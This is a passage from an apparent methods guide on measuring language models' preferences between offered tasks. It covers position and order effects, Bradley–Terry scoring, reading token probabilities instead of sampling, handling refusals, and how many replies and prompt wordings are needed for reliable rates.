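Balancing the order stops a position effect from favouring either option, but it doesn't restore the rate the model would have without the effect. The rates of 98 and 12 percent come from a preference of 1 for the translation and a position effect of 3, both in log-odds. The log-odds of choosing the translation are 1 + 3 = 4 when it comes first and 1 − 3 = −2 when it comes second. The two rates average 55 percent, but without the position effect the model would choose the translation 73 percent of the time.

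The table keeps the preference at 1 and varies the position effect.

| Position effect | Translation first | Translation second | Average rate | Rate from average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 73% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 73% |
| 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 73% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 1.8% | 51% | 73% |

The average stays on the correct side of 50 percent but moves closer to it. Two models with the same preference can therefore have balanced accept rates of 69 and 55 percent, and a reader who compared only the averages would conclude that one has a stronger preference for translating.

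Averaging the log-odds from the two orders recovers the 73 percent, as it did for the pull towards "yes", provided that the position effect is equally strong in both orders. In the example, (4 − 2)/2 is 1, which corresponds to 73 percent. But when a rate is close to 0 or 100 percent, a single reply can change the estimate considerably. Suppose a researcher collects 50 replies in each order and the model chooses the translation 6 times when it comes second. The estimate is 72 percent if the model chooses the translation 49 times when it comes first, and 64 percent if it does so 48 times.

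The calculation fails with rates of 100 and 0 percent because both log-odds are infinite. Statisticians often add half a reply to each count to avoid this. Here, with counts of 50 out of 50 and 0 out of 50, the estimate would then be exactly 50 percent, whatever the model's preference. The replies contain no information about the size of the preference, so the researcher needs other evidence, such as comparisons with other options.

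### The Bradley–Terry model with a position term

A researcher can analyse comparisons among several options together with the Bradley–Terry model that Wang and colleagues used for their Elo estimates. In log-odds, with a score β_i for each option i and a position term α, the formula is

log-odds(i over j, i first) = β_i − β_j + α

The position term, α, changes sign when j comes first. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of where people prefer advertisements in a chatbot's replies, credits this term to Davidson and Beaver (1977). It adds a second term that allows ties, which would also suit a menu with a neutral answer.

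The position term, α, helps most when a study has few replies per pair. In Wang and colleagues' Quora experiment, each question was paired with only nine others, in random order. By chance, about 18 percent of questions would come first in at most two or at least seven of their nine pairs. Without α, a model that favours the first option would make the questions that rarely came first look less popular than they are, and those that often came first look more popular.

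Each question was compared only with questions that had the same index number, which left 20 groups with no comparisons between them. Scores from different groups share a scale only because the fitting method pulls all scores towards zero. To compare every option, a researcher needs a chain of comparisons that links them all.

When order decides nearly every choice between two options, comparing each with a third option can also reveal how strongly the model prefers one to the other. Suppose that, in log-odds, the model prefers a translation task to a sorting task by 1, while being listed first adds 5 to either task. If each is instead compared with a dull task that scores 5 below translation and 4 below sorting, and the dull task is listed first, the model will choose translation 50 percent of the time and sorting 27 percent of the time. Those rates correspond to log-odds of 0 and −1, which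 differ by the original 1.

All of this assumes that α is the same for every pair. This is doubtful when a study mixes different kinds of choice, since 11 of the 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested had position effects that changed direction between questions and professional tasks. α may also vary within one kind of choice, if a model favours the first of two good options but the second of two bad ones.

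Suppose the position effect α is +2 for half the pairs in a study and −2 for the other half. The fitted α will be close to zero. If a pair appeared in only one order, the fit will count its position effect as a preference. If a pair appeared equally often in both orders, the estimated preference will have the right direction but be too small. For example, a true difference of 1 produces choice rates of 95 percent in one order and 27 percent in the other. These average 61 percent, which gives an estimated difference of about 0.45.

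*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) defends using a single position coefficient by arguing that random order limits how much an error in the coefficient can affect the scores. The effect on any score falls with the square root of the number of comparisons. This is a good argument for that study, where the position effect was small. But it is only approximate, and the approximation gets worse as the position effect grows, so the argument is much weaker for a model such as Llama 3.3 70B, whose α on professional tasks was about 5.5 in log-odds.

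Asking some pairs repeatedly in both orders directly tests whether they share the same α. Half the difference between a pair's log-odds in the two orders is an estimate of its α. Suppose the model chooses an option in one pair 80 percent of the time when it comes first and 40 percent when it comes second, while the figures for an option in another pair are 60 and 55 percent. The estimates are 0.90 and 0.10. With 50 replies per pair in each order, they differ by about 2.6 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence against a shared α. With many pairs, a researcher can fit a separate α for each type of task and check whether this predicts new choices better than a single α. *Interpretable Feature Discovery* also fits separate coefficients, as a check on the model that judges its comparisons.

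Some researchers combine the results from the two orders before fitting scores, as *Who can we trust?* (2026) does for language models that judge pairs of texts. Averaging probabilities carries the shrinkage toward 50% into the scores, so it is better to average log-odds when neither rate is 0 or 1.

### A balanced design and an unbiased model

In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2026) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas about matters such as family and work. The models had to pick one of ten answers to each dilemma, one for each of ten cultural regions. The researchers arranged the answers in a separate Latin square for each of seven subject areas and scored the resulting balance at 99.8 percent.

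That score describes the prompts, and the researchers could have calculated it before any model replied. Testing for a position effect requires looking at the models' choices. A Latin square ensures that each region benefits equally often from a model's tendency to pick the first answer, but it can't reduce that tendency. Rahman and Salam nevertheless credit the Latin square for ordering effects they call negligible.

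The choices show a position effect. If position didn't matter, each region would get 10 percent of its selections from the prompts that listed it first. Eastern Europe got 15.5 percent of its selections from those prompts and 6.4 percent from the prompts that listed it eighth. The models chose the Eastern European answer 2,086 times in total, so they chose it about 8.7 percent of the time when it came first and 3.6 percent when it came eighth.

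The researchers call this negligible because Eastern Europe's Cramér's V, a statistic that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.088, and they treated anything below 0.10 as negligible. That threshold is too lenient for measuring preferences, because a choice rate can change more than twofold and still fall below it. The figures also pool all 17 models, so opposite effects in different models could have cancelled out.

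The study's main finding is that every model chose the Nordic answer most often, on average 20.2 percent of the time. This wasn't because Nordic answers came first more often, since the Latin square balanced positions across dilemmas. But each model answered each dilemma only about once. The study therefore supports conclusions about regions in general, while a researcher interested in one particular set of answers has to vary the order within that set.

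### Corrections that go too far or hide the problem

SCOPE, the method that Jeong and colleagues propose for tests with right answers, puts the right answer mostly in positions that the model seldom picks, rather than in every position equally often. It first sends the model 1,000 prompts with meaningless options and records how often the model picks each position. It then places the right answer in each position with a probability inversely proportional to that rate. It also tends to place the most similar wrong answer far from the right one.

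SCOPE is meant to ensure that a model guessing by position alone is right 1/n of the time on questions with n options. The paper states this as a theorem, but its proof shows only that the rate is at most 1/n, and equal to it only when the model has no position bias. Suppose a model picks the first of two meaningless options 90 percent of the time. SCOPE then puts the right answer first 10 percent of the time, so the model guesses correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 percent. Ordinary counterbalancing puts the right answer first half the time, which gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 50 percent, however biased the model is.

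SCOPE therefore over-corrects, and more so for more biased models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four-option questions, Jeong and colleagues report a guessing rate of 0.4 percent, compared with a neutral rate of 25 percent. At that rate, the model picked at least one position no more than about four times in the 1,000 prompts, so the placement depended heavily on a few replies.

The results are also hard to rely on. According to the paper's text, SCOPE raised the number of questions Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly all five times from 96 to 104, but the table beside it lists 337 and 398. SCOPE's placement would distort a measured accept rate, since the biased model in the example would accept only 18 percent of the time despite having no preference. The meaningless prompts could still be an easy way to spot a bias, although its size may differ with real offers.

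Ok and colleagues' study of corrections shows that two methods can improve a bias score equally but differ in how much they reduce the effect of order. PriDe and a method that multiplies each option's probability under one order by its probability under the reverse order both lowered the spread of accuracy across letters from 0.064 to 0.036, but only the second substantially reduced the number of choices that depended on order.

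Even that improvement needs careful interpretation, because the share of questions that the models consistently got wrong rose by 6.2 points, more than twice the 2.8-point rise in accuracy. About two in five of the answers that stopped changing had settled on a wrong option. When an offer has no right answer, there is no accuracy to check, so a choice that becomes consistent after a correction may only reflect how the method resolves a near-tie.

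The problem is starker with two options, because multiplying the probabilities from both orders, which is the same as adding the log-odds, gives the same corrected choice whichever order a researcher starts with. This is true even if the model itself always picks the first option. These experiments used open-weight models on tests with right answers, but the two-option result follows from arithmetic and applies to any model.

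### Reporting each order

Researchers should therefore report a balanced accept rate with the rate for each order, as in "55 percent (98 percent when the translation comes first, 12 percent when it comes second)". Readers can then see the position effect, calculate the average log-odds and recognize a pair for which that calculation fails. If labels vary too, researchers should report all four rates, one for each combination of order and labels, because averaging over labels can likewise hide a label effect. For longer lists, they should report the offered option's rate in each position.

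The number of replies used to calculate each rate also matters, because an answer that changes after a swap may have changed anyway. Ok and colleagues asked three commercial models the same test questions again, either in the same order or in a different one. GPT-6 Luna changed its answer on 16.8 percent of questions when the order stayed the same and on 21.0 percent when it changed. The rates were 6.2 and 6.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra, and 1.7 and 1.6 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol, so neither of these two models showed a clear effect of order beyond the variation between repeats.

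## Can the choice probability be read directly instead of sampled?

A researcher who can see the model's probability for each answer doesn't need to sample repeatedly. If a one-letter answer at T = 1 has a 70.5 percent probability of being "A" (the translation) and a 26 percent probability of being "B", the researcher can calculate the accept rate among valid replies from one request, as 70.5 / (70.5 + 26), or 73 percent.

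Counting sampled replies gives the same figure on average as reading the probability directly. Each valid reply scores 1 with a probability of 0.73 and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.73 and its variance is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.2. A rate counted from 100 valid replies would have a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, whereas the direct reading is 0.73 every time, apart from small rounding differences between runs.

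A design with 20 prompt versions and ten replies to each would therefore need 20 requests instead of 200. Reading the probabilities directly also helps when order decides nearly every choice. Fifty acceptances out of 50 in one order and none out of 50 in the other don't show how strong the preference is. Token probabilities might show that the two rates are 99.99 and 0.09 percent, which are log-odds of about 9 and −7. If the position effect is equally strong in both orders, averaging the log-odds cancels it and leaves a preference of about 1, or 73 percent.

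### The token that settles the choice

Models often write a few words before they name an option. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, extend the method to such replies by reading the probabilities at the pivot token, the first token that shows unambiguously which option the model has chosen. In "I would choose to buy Pampers", the pivot is the token that begins the brand name. The model belief in option j is its probability at that point, divided by the total for all the options:

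b(j) = P(j) / Σ_k P(k)

The pivot can come at a different place in each reply, and the words before it can change the probabilities. The average still comes out right. Given the words before the pivot, the model names option j with probability b(j), so the average of b(j) over many replies equals the choice probability. The variance of a counted choice splits into two parts:

variance of the choice = variance of b + average of b(1 − b)

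The last term comes from drawing the pivot token. Reading the probabilities removes it and leaves only the variation that the earlier words cause.

### A pricing experiment

Sun and Zhang tested this by asking GPT-4o to buy Pampers diapers, Huggies diapers or neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents each, while the price of Pampers varied from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps. They collected 1,000 replies at each of the 16 prices, at a temperature of 1.

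Averaged over the prices, the variance was 0.1109 for counted choices and 0.0046 for readings, so counting would need about 24 times as many replies for the same precision. Each extra cent lowered the log-odds of buying Pampers by an estimated 0.463. To come within 10 percent of that value 95 percent of the time, the researchers needed 5 replies per price with readings and 93 with counting. To come within 5 percent, they needed 16 with readings and 383 with counting.

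The two methods differed most with one reply per price, when reading the probabilities directly gave an average price sensitivity estimate of −0.468 and counting choices gave −8.754. With so few replies, the counted choices can switch completely from one brand to the other at a single price, which makes the fitted sensitivity very large. With 100 replies per price, the two methods gave almost the same estimate.

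Reading the choice probability directly gives a more precise estimate only for the prompts a researcher uses. Every prompt in this experiment named Pampers before Huggies, although it described the brands as "in no particular order". We therefore can't tell from the 16,000 replies how much of Pampers' average share of 68 percent came from being named first.

### Other temperatures

The probability read directly matches the sampled rate only if the software draws tokens at T = 1 from the full vocabulary. For a one-letter answer, the two-option formula converts a reading at T = 1 into the rate at another temperature. But if the model writes words before the pivot, temperature also changes which words it writes.

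Suppose a reply can open in two ways. At T = 1, one opening has a probability of 80 percent and leads to the translation 70 percent of the time, and the other leads to it 10 percent of the time. Readings and counts then both average 58 percent. At T = 0.5, the likelier opening appears in 94 percent of replies, and the counted rate rises to 80 percent. If the software still reports probabilities for T = 1, the readings average 66 percent, which is not the choice probability at either temperature.

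Sun and Zhang found a similar gap when Pampers were priced at 31 cents. Below T = 1, the sampled choices favoured Pampers more heavily than at T = 1, while the average probability read directly stayed close to its T = 1 level. Above T = 1, both moved towards equal shares, but the sampled choices did so faster.

### One reading after reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, the text before the pivot may almost entirely determine its choice. If the reasoning favours the translation in 60 percent of replies and the model follows its reasoning 99 percent of the time, the probability of choosing the translation, read at the pivot of a single reply, will be either 99 or 1 percent, while the overall choice probability is about 60 percent.

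Averaging many readings would give the right answer but save very little, as the table shows.

| Kind of answer | Variance of a counted choice | Variance of a reading | Counted replies needed per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter, 73% | 0.20 | 0 | One reading is enough |
| GPT-4o's diaper choices | 0.11 | 0.005 | 24 |
| Reasoned answer, 60% | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.04 |

Sun and Zhang propose model belief as the default measure for research of this kind. They include a caveat about reasoning models, but it seems too mild to me.

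They acknowledge that companies may hide the reasoning, and that the pivot is hard to find when a model weighs several options before it decides. But even when the reasoning is visible and the pivot is obvious, reading the probability directly saves almost no sampling once the reasoning has settled the choice. Asking for the decision first restores the saving, but it measures the model's immediate answer rather than the one it reaches after reasoning.

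### Reading preferences between tasks

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) used token probabilities to test whether training a model on text about its users changes which tasks it prefers. They trained copies of the open-weight model Qwen3 32B on invented documents. One set showed people mostly using AI to help others, and another showed people mostly using it to exploit others.

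The researchers then told the models to pick one of two tasks, name its letter and complete it. Each task had a stated beneficiary, such as the user, a third party or the model itself. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and read the first-token probabilities of "A" and "B". They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a position term to 2,272 comparisons for each language model.

A Bradley–Terry fit determines only the differences between scores, so it needs a zero point. Kumar and colleagues included opting out as a choice and fixed its utility at zero, so a positive utility means that the model would rather do the task than opt out. Every kind of task had a lower utility in all the trained models than in the original model, but the same result would also appear if training had made opting out more attractive.

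Differences in utility between tasks don't depend on the zero point. The original model's utility for helping the user was 1.57 higher than for helping a third party, and the difference was 0.15 in the model trained on exploitative users. If these utilities are in log-odds, as is usual, the original model would choose to help the user 83 percent of the time, and the other model 54 percent.

The two letters together had a probability of 1.000 in every model, so almost no probability went to other tokens. This needs checking because dividing each letter's probability by their total would hide a small total.

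### Which models still reveal their probabilities?

Access to token probabilities has become worse for the newest commercial models. Google added them to Gemini on its Vertex AI service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that the feature had suddenly stopped working. J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, and someone who appears to be on Google's staff replied that the 3.X models no longer return the probabilities and that this is intended.

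According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, newer reasoning models may not support every setting. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users quote an error message that rules out token probabilities for reasoning models, although GPT-5.1 still returned some. The documentation of AI SDK, a programming toolkit, lists token probabilities, temperature and top-p as unsupported for GPT-6 and later models. When a model doesn't return token probabilities, researchers have to estimate its choice probabilities by sampling many replies and counting how often it picks each option.

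A service that reveals probabilities may do so only for the most likely tokens. GPT-4o returns the top 20, and *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning about fables, found the answer labels consistently among them. An option missing from a list of 20 has a probability below 5 percent, but its exact value is unknown.

### One answer, several tokens

The same answer can begin with different tokens, such as "A", "(A" or "A" with a space before it. Suppose the probabilities are 30 percent for "A", 40 for "B", 25 for "(A" and 5 for "(B". Option A then has 43 percent of the probability on the plain letters, but 55 percent of the probability on all four tokens.

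In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this problem in lm-polygraph, a software library for measuring models' uncertainty. The library asks a model whether an answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", then reads the probability of the word "True". On 500 trivia questions, the most likely first token was "(A" or "(B" at least 463 times for each of three Qwen3 models. The probability of "True" ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 47 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Comparing the probabilities of "(A" and "(B" instead raised this to 86 percent.

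Comparing "True" with "False" also reached 86 percent, even though both words had very low probabilities. A reading may therefore be meaningless when the total probability of the answer words is low, but the researcher has to test whether it is.

Results can also depend on whether the space before an answer letter belongs to the same token as the letter. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025) studied this in another paper called *Mind the Gap*. According to Guo and colleagues, the difference changed accuracy by up to 11 percent and altered the ranking of models.

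A high total probability across the options doesn't guarantee a useful reading either. When Guo and colleagues added a space before each of five numerical ratings, this total rose from almost zero to 99 percent in one model. But all five ratings now began with the same token, the space, so their scores were identical.

### When the first token isn't the answer

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most likely answer letter at the first token with the answer the model went on to write. They gave six models 414 opinion questions, each with its options in ten orders. The two answers differed in up to 66.2 percent of cases for Llama 2 7B, partly because it often refused to answer, and in 13.3 percent for Llama 2 70B.

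Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch between first-token scores and written answers in most of them but didn't remove it. For Llama 2 70B, adding an example of the answer format that ended in "Answer: C" increased the mismatch. "C" then had the highest first-token score about 85 percent of the time, while the written answers were spread more evenly. In five of the six models, the written answers also changed less than the first-token choices when the options were reordered. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found written answers more robust wherever the two disagreed.

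Those models are old, but Guo and colleagues produced a more extreme failure in newer ones. Their prompt quoted a reading question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right and allowed only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as an answer. Qwen3 models usually began by answering the quoted question. Qwen3 4B typically assigned the five permitted numbers a total probability of about 3 in a quadrillion.

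Rescaling those traces still produced a normal-looking forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, the forecast was higher for a question the reader got right than for one the reader got wrong 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. When Guo and colleagues started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the figure rose to 62 percent. The same error could occur when a model is offered a task whose description contains its own instructions, such as a quiz.

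The share of probability that falls on the permitted answers depends as much on the prompt as on the model. Qwen3 32B put all its probability on the two letters in Kumar and colleagues' task choices, but typically put only 0.4 percent on the permitted numbers in this test. A researcher can check this total and also let the model finish some of its replies and read them. Starting the reply for the model often corrects the measurement, but it creates a new version of the prompt and makes it harder for the model to refuse.

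### Refusals and the denominator

Suppose that in 100 requests, a model accepts the translation 45 times, declines it and picks the sorting task 30 times, and refuses to pick either 25 times, perhaps because it claims to have no preferences. The accept rate is 45 out of 75 valid replies, or 60 percent, compared with 45 percent of all requests.

The 60 percent is how often the model chose the translation when it made a choice. The 45 percent is more useful for estimating how often a request ends in a translation. Neither figure can show what the model would have chosen in the 25 cases where it didn't pick a task. If it had picked one every time, its accept rate could have been anywhere from 45 to 70 percent, so these replies don't establish that it leans towards the translation.

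Using token probabilities also requires deciding whether to count refusals. If a model assigns 45 percent to "A", 30 percent to "B" and 25 percent to words that begin a refusal, the probability of choosing A is 45 percent with refusals counted and 60 percent without them. The two letters' total of 75 percent corresponds to the share of valid replies if the first token determines the answer. It doesn't always, since "A" can also begin a sentence such as "A clever question!"

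Counting sampled replies at least shows how many are invalid. Sampling one-token replies to Guo and colleagues' prompt would have produced almost no valid ones, whereas the rescaled probabilities looked like ordinary answers. A program that resends each request until it gets a valid reply hides the invalid ones again. In the example, it would need about 133 requests to collect 100 valid replies, and would report 60 percent without showing the refusals.

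Some replies counted as invalid are choices in an unexpected form, such as "I'd go with the letter". Wang, Ma and colleagues found that simple text matching classified only 55 percent of written answers correctly, while a language model they trained on about 1,000 labelled replies classified 99 percent correctly. A poor matching rule can therefore account for many of the replies counted as invalid.

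The choice of denominator can also distort comparisons between models. On a test of difficult science questions, Kumar and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if their software couldn't extract an answer. This happened in 25.3 percent of the original model's replies and in 3.0 to 10.6 percent of the trained models' replies, so they warn that the original model's lower score doesn't show that training improved scientific reasoning. For their questions about users' motives, they left unreadable replies out of the denominator and tracked them separately.

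## How many samples are enough?

When a model's token probabilities aren't available, a researcher has to count replies, and the count would come out differently if the researcher ran the experiment again. The standard error is the typical size of this random variation. For one prompt version with choice probability p and n replies,

standard error = √(p(1−p)/n)

A 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured rate to 1.96 above it. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95 percent of these intervals would contain the true rate. The table gives the margin on either side, in percentage points.

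| Replies | Margin at a rate of 50% | Margin at a rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 | 19 |
| 40 | 15 | 9 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 |
| 400 | 5 | 3 |

With 40 replies, a measured rate of 50 percent is compatible with true rates from about 35 to 65 percent. Halving that margin of about 15 points takes four times as many replies, or 160.

The formula assumes independent replies, so each needs a new conversation. Even then, conditions on the provider's servers may affect many replies at once (Broadwater, 2026, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*). The true margin would then usually be wider than the formula gives.

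### Rates near 0 and 100 percent

The simple interval breaks down near the ends of the scale. If a model accepts 9 times out of 10, it runs from 71 to 109 percent. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, with the standard error calculated from the possible true rate. With p̂ for the measured rate and z = 1.96, its ends are

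(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 9 acceptances out of 10, this gives 60 to 98 percent. The exact interval, calculated directly from binomial probabilities, is slightly wider, at 55.5 to 99.7 percent.

If a model never accepts in 50 replies, the simple formula gives a margin of zero. But a model with a true acceptance rate of r would refuse 50 times in a row with probability (1−r)^50, which is still 5 percent when r is 5.8 percent. The one-sided upper limit on the true rate is therefore about 6 percent, while the two-sided Wilson and exact intervals both reach 7.1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of replies approximates the one-sided limit well. To bring that limit below 1 percent, a researcher needs about 300 replies without an acceptance.

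If a model accepts once in 100,000 replies, you would need about 300,000 replies for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one acceptance. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study how often random inputs make a small model favour a particular token. They consider plain sampling infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Even methods that search for such inputs often find none and return an estimate of zero.

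### Adding prompt versions

Suppose a researcher draws V wordings at random from a large population of possible wordings and collects m replies to each. The variance of the average accept rate is then

variance = σ²_between/V + E[p(1−p)]/(V·m)

Here σ²_between is the variance of the choice probability between wordings, and E[p(1−p)] is the average variance within a wording. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same formula for test questions. Extra replies per wording reduce only the variance from sampling.

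In an invented example, a model chooses an option 50 percent of the time on average, and the probability of that choice has a standard deviation of 0.3 between wordings. The total variance of a single reply is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Differences between wordings account for 0.3² = 0.09 of it, which leaves 0.16 within wordings. With 12 wordings and 40 replies to each, the variance of the estimated average is 0.09/12 + 0.16/480 = 0.0078, which gives a standard error of 8.9 percentage points. The table compares this design with others.

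| Wordings | Replies to each | Total replies | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 14.4 points |
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 9.4 points |
| 12 | 40 | 480 | 8.9 points |
| 12 | 400 | 4,800 | 8.7 points |
| 48 | 10 | 480 | 4.7 points |
| 480 | 1 | 480 | 2.3 points |

With 12 wordings, increasing the number of replies from 480 to 4,800 hardly reduces the standard error, but spreading 480 replies over 48 wordings nearly halves it.

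The binomial formula gives a standard error of 2.3 points for any 480 replies with an average rate of 50 percent. That is correct if the replies come from 480 separate wordings, but almost four times too small if they come from 12 wordings. Collecting more data can make this mistake worse. In simulations by Messing, confidence intervals that left out variation from the prompt and other design choices contained the true value less often as the number of test items grew, because the intervals became narrower while the omitted error didn't shrink.

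To avoid the mistake, a researcher can calculate the accept rate for each wording and divide the standard deviation of those rates by √V. In the example, the 12 rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.31, so the standard error is again 8.9 points. With so few wordings, the multiplier for a 95 percent interval is 2.2 instead of 1.96, which makes the margin about 19 points. A margin of 10 points would take about 41 wordings with ten replies each.

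A bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the data, has to resample whole wordings with all their replies. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, similarly resample whole test questions with all their phrasings, and warn that resampling individual answers would underestimate the uncertainty.

### More wordings or more replies?

Miller analyzes a case very similar to the invented one, with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one reply per question, two replies reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of replies can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

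How far repeats can reduce the variance depends on the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in single replies that comes from differences between questions or wordings. It is 0.36 in the invented example. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found values from 0.59 to 0.95 on a programming benchmark. At 0.95, unlimited repeats would reduce the variance by only 5 percent.

Reading the choice probabilities directly has the same limit. With 12 wordings, the standard error only falls from 8.9 to 8.7 points.

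Setting the temperature to zero is worse. Miller points out that this can turn sampling variance into variance between questions, which repeats can't reduce. If half the wordings in the example favour accepting and half favour declining, and the model answers immediately at T = 0, the standard error with 12 wordings rises to 14.4 points, the same as with one reply per wording at T = 1.

New wordings take work to write and check, so one reply to each isn't always the best use of a budget. If preparing a wording costs as much as C replies, the most precise design for a given budget has about

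m = √(C × within-wording variance / between-wording variance)

replies per wording. If a new wording costs as much as 50 replies, this is √(50 × 0.16/0.09), or about 9.

Repeats are also necessary for measuring how much the wording matters, because one reply per wording can't separate its effect from sampling noise.

Adding more wordings helps much less when wording has little effect. In Messing's safety data, wording accounted for less than 0.5 percent of the variance. If the standard deviation between wordings were 0.05 instead of 0.3, 12 wordings with 40 replies each would give a standard error of 2.7 points, and 48 wordings with ten replies each would give 2.4. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find where the variance comes from before running the rest of the study. On a knowledge test, using every prompt three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan based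 on such a pilot.

### When the versions are a complete set

The between-version term applies only when the versions are a sample from a larger set. The four combinations of order and label for two options are a complete set. Another experiment with the same design would use the same four, so only the sampling of replies adds error. If the 12 versions in the example were a complete set, the standard error would be √(0.16/480), or 1.8 points.

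Most designs mix the two. Suppose the 12 versions are three wordings, each in all four combinations of order and label. If wording accounts for 0.03 of the 0.09 between-version variance and has the same effect in every combination, the variance is 0.03/3 + 0.16/480. The standard error is about 10 points, because the researcher has sampled only three wordings.

Researchers can also legitimately report the rate for exactly these three wordings, with the smaller error, but they can't use that error to support a claim about how the model responds to the offer in general. Messing notes that a guide from the US standards agency NIST similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population its questions represent.

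Even a large set of wordings may not be a random sample. Jo and Wilson argue that test questions are not independent draws from the ways people could phrase them, because they usually all come from the same people or process. They gave seven small open-weight models 20 reworded versions of each question in eight tasks. A model's accuracy on a task's original wording differed from its average over the new ones by up to 15 points, in either direction. Forty-eight paraphrases from one language model could share a style that shifts the accept rate, and the formula would not include that error.

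### Are three replies enough?

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested how often four small open-weight models changed their response to the same harmful request. Each model received each of 876 requests 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen treated the most common of the 20 labels for each request as correct and checked how often smaller samples gave the same label. A single reply matched it 92.5 percent of the time, the majority of three 95.1 percent and the majority of ten 97.8 percent. Larsen therefore recommends at least three replies per request for 95 percent reliability.

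Much of this agreement comes from easy cases. On 68 percent of the requests, all 20 labels were the same, so any sample had to match. Judging from the overall figures, on the other 32 percent one reply matched about 77 percent of the time and three replies about 85 percent. The smaller samples also came from the same 20 replies that defined the correct label, which makes them look more reliable than they are. At T = 1, with five replies defining the correct label, a sample of three of those five matched it only 94.8 percent of the time.

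A majority label is also much easier to estimate than a rate. Models that accept 55 and 95 percent of the time have the same majority label, and three replies can only give a rate of 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. Even the majority is hard to estimate when the rate is near one half. If a model accepts 60 percent of the time, the majority of three replies is "accept" only 65 percent of the time, and a researcher would need about 65 replies to raise that to 95 percent.

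### Do estimates settle after 20 to 50 replies?

Broadwater also sent models the same harmful requests repeatedly and measured how often they failed to respond safely. The estimates stabilised after about 20 to 50 replies per prompt, and further replies reduced the uncertainty less and less.

Under the binomial formula, the margin of error shrinks gradually as replies are added, with no threshold at 20 or 50. For a single prompt with a rate of one half, the margin is 22 points with 20 replies, 14 with 50 and 7 with 200. A running average looks steadier as it grows because each new reply counts for less. The 51st reply can move the estimate by at most 2 points, even if the estimate is still 14 points from the true rate. Broadwater also averaged the curves over many prompts, which makes them steadier than the estimate for any single prompt. Twenty to 50 replies can be enough for that average,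 or for a rough estimate of one prompt's rate.

Broadwater presents the study as evidence that a few replies per prompt can miss failures. Google's Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 for safety with three replies to each of 90 prompts, but failed in 19.5 percent of replies with 100 replies per prompt. The published labels for the larger sample would give a score of about 0.876 under the same scoring rule. Three replies per prompt should give the same average score as 100, only less precisely, and a gap of 0.1 is unlikely to arise by chance with 270 replies. The two stages probably differed in some other way, such as how the scores were combined.

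Some other statistics depend directly on the number of replies per prompt. Broadwater reports the share of prompts with no failures, and Larsen reports the share with any change of label. A prompt with a failure rate of 2 percent has a 94 percent chance of showing no failures in three replies, but only a 13 percent chance in 100 replies. Researchers therefore can't compare these shares between studies that collected different numbers of replies per prompt.

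### More questions instead of more repeats

Jo and Wilson recommend at least three phrasings per question, then as many questions as the budget allows. They advise against repeating each phrasing, because the randomness of single replies averages out over many questions. They also suggest giving more phrasings to the questions whose answers vary most in a pilot.

This is good advice for an average over many questions, such as how often a model accepts tasks of a certain kind. A single offer is only one question, so the equivalent is to add wordings. Three wordings are too few to show how much wording matters. If the choice probabilities are roughly normally distributed, the true standard deviation between wordings could be from half to six times the value estimated from three of them. With 12 wordings, the range is 0.7 to 1.7 times the estimate.

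### Comparing two rates

A researcher might want to know whether shortening the letter makes the model more willing to translate it. Comparing two rates takes more replies than estimating one, because both measurements contain error. With 100 replies for each offer and rates near one half, the margin for the difference is 14 points. The number of replies needed for each offer is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

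The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

| True rates | Replies needed for each offer |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 91 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 |
| 90% and 95% | 432 |

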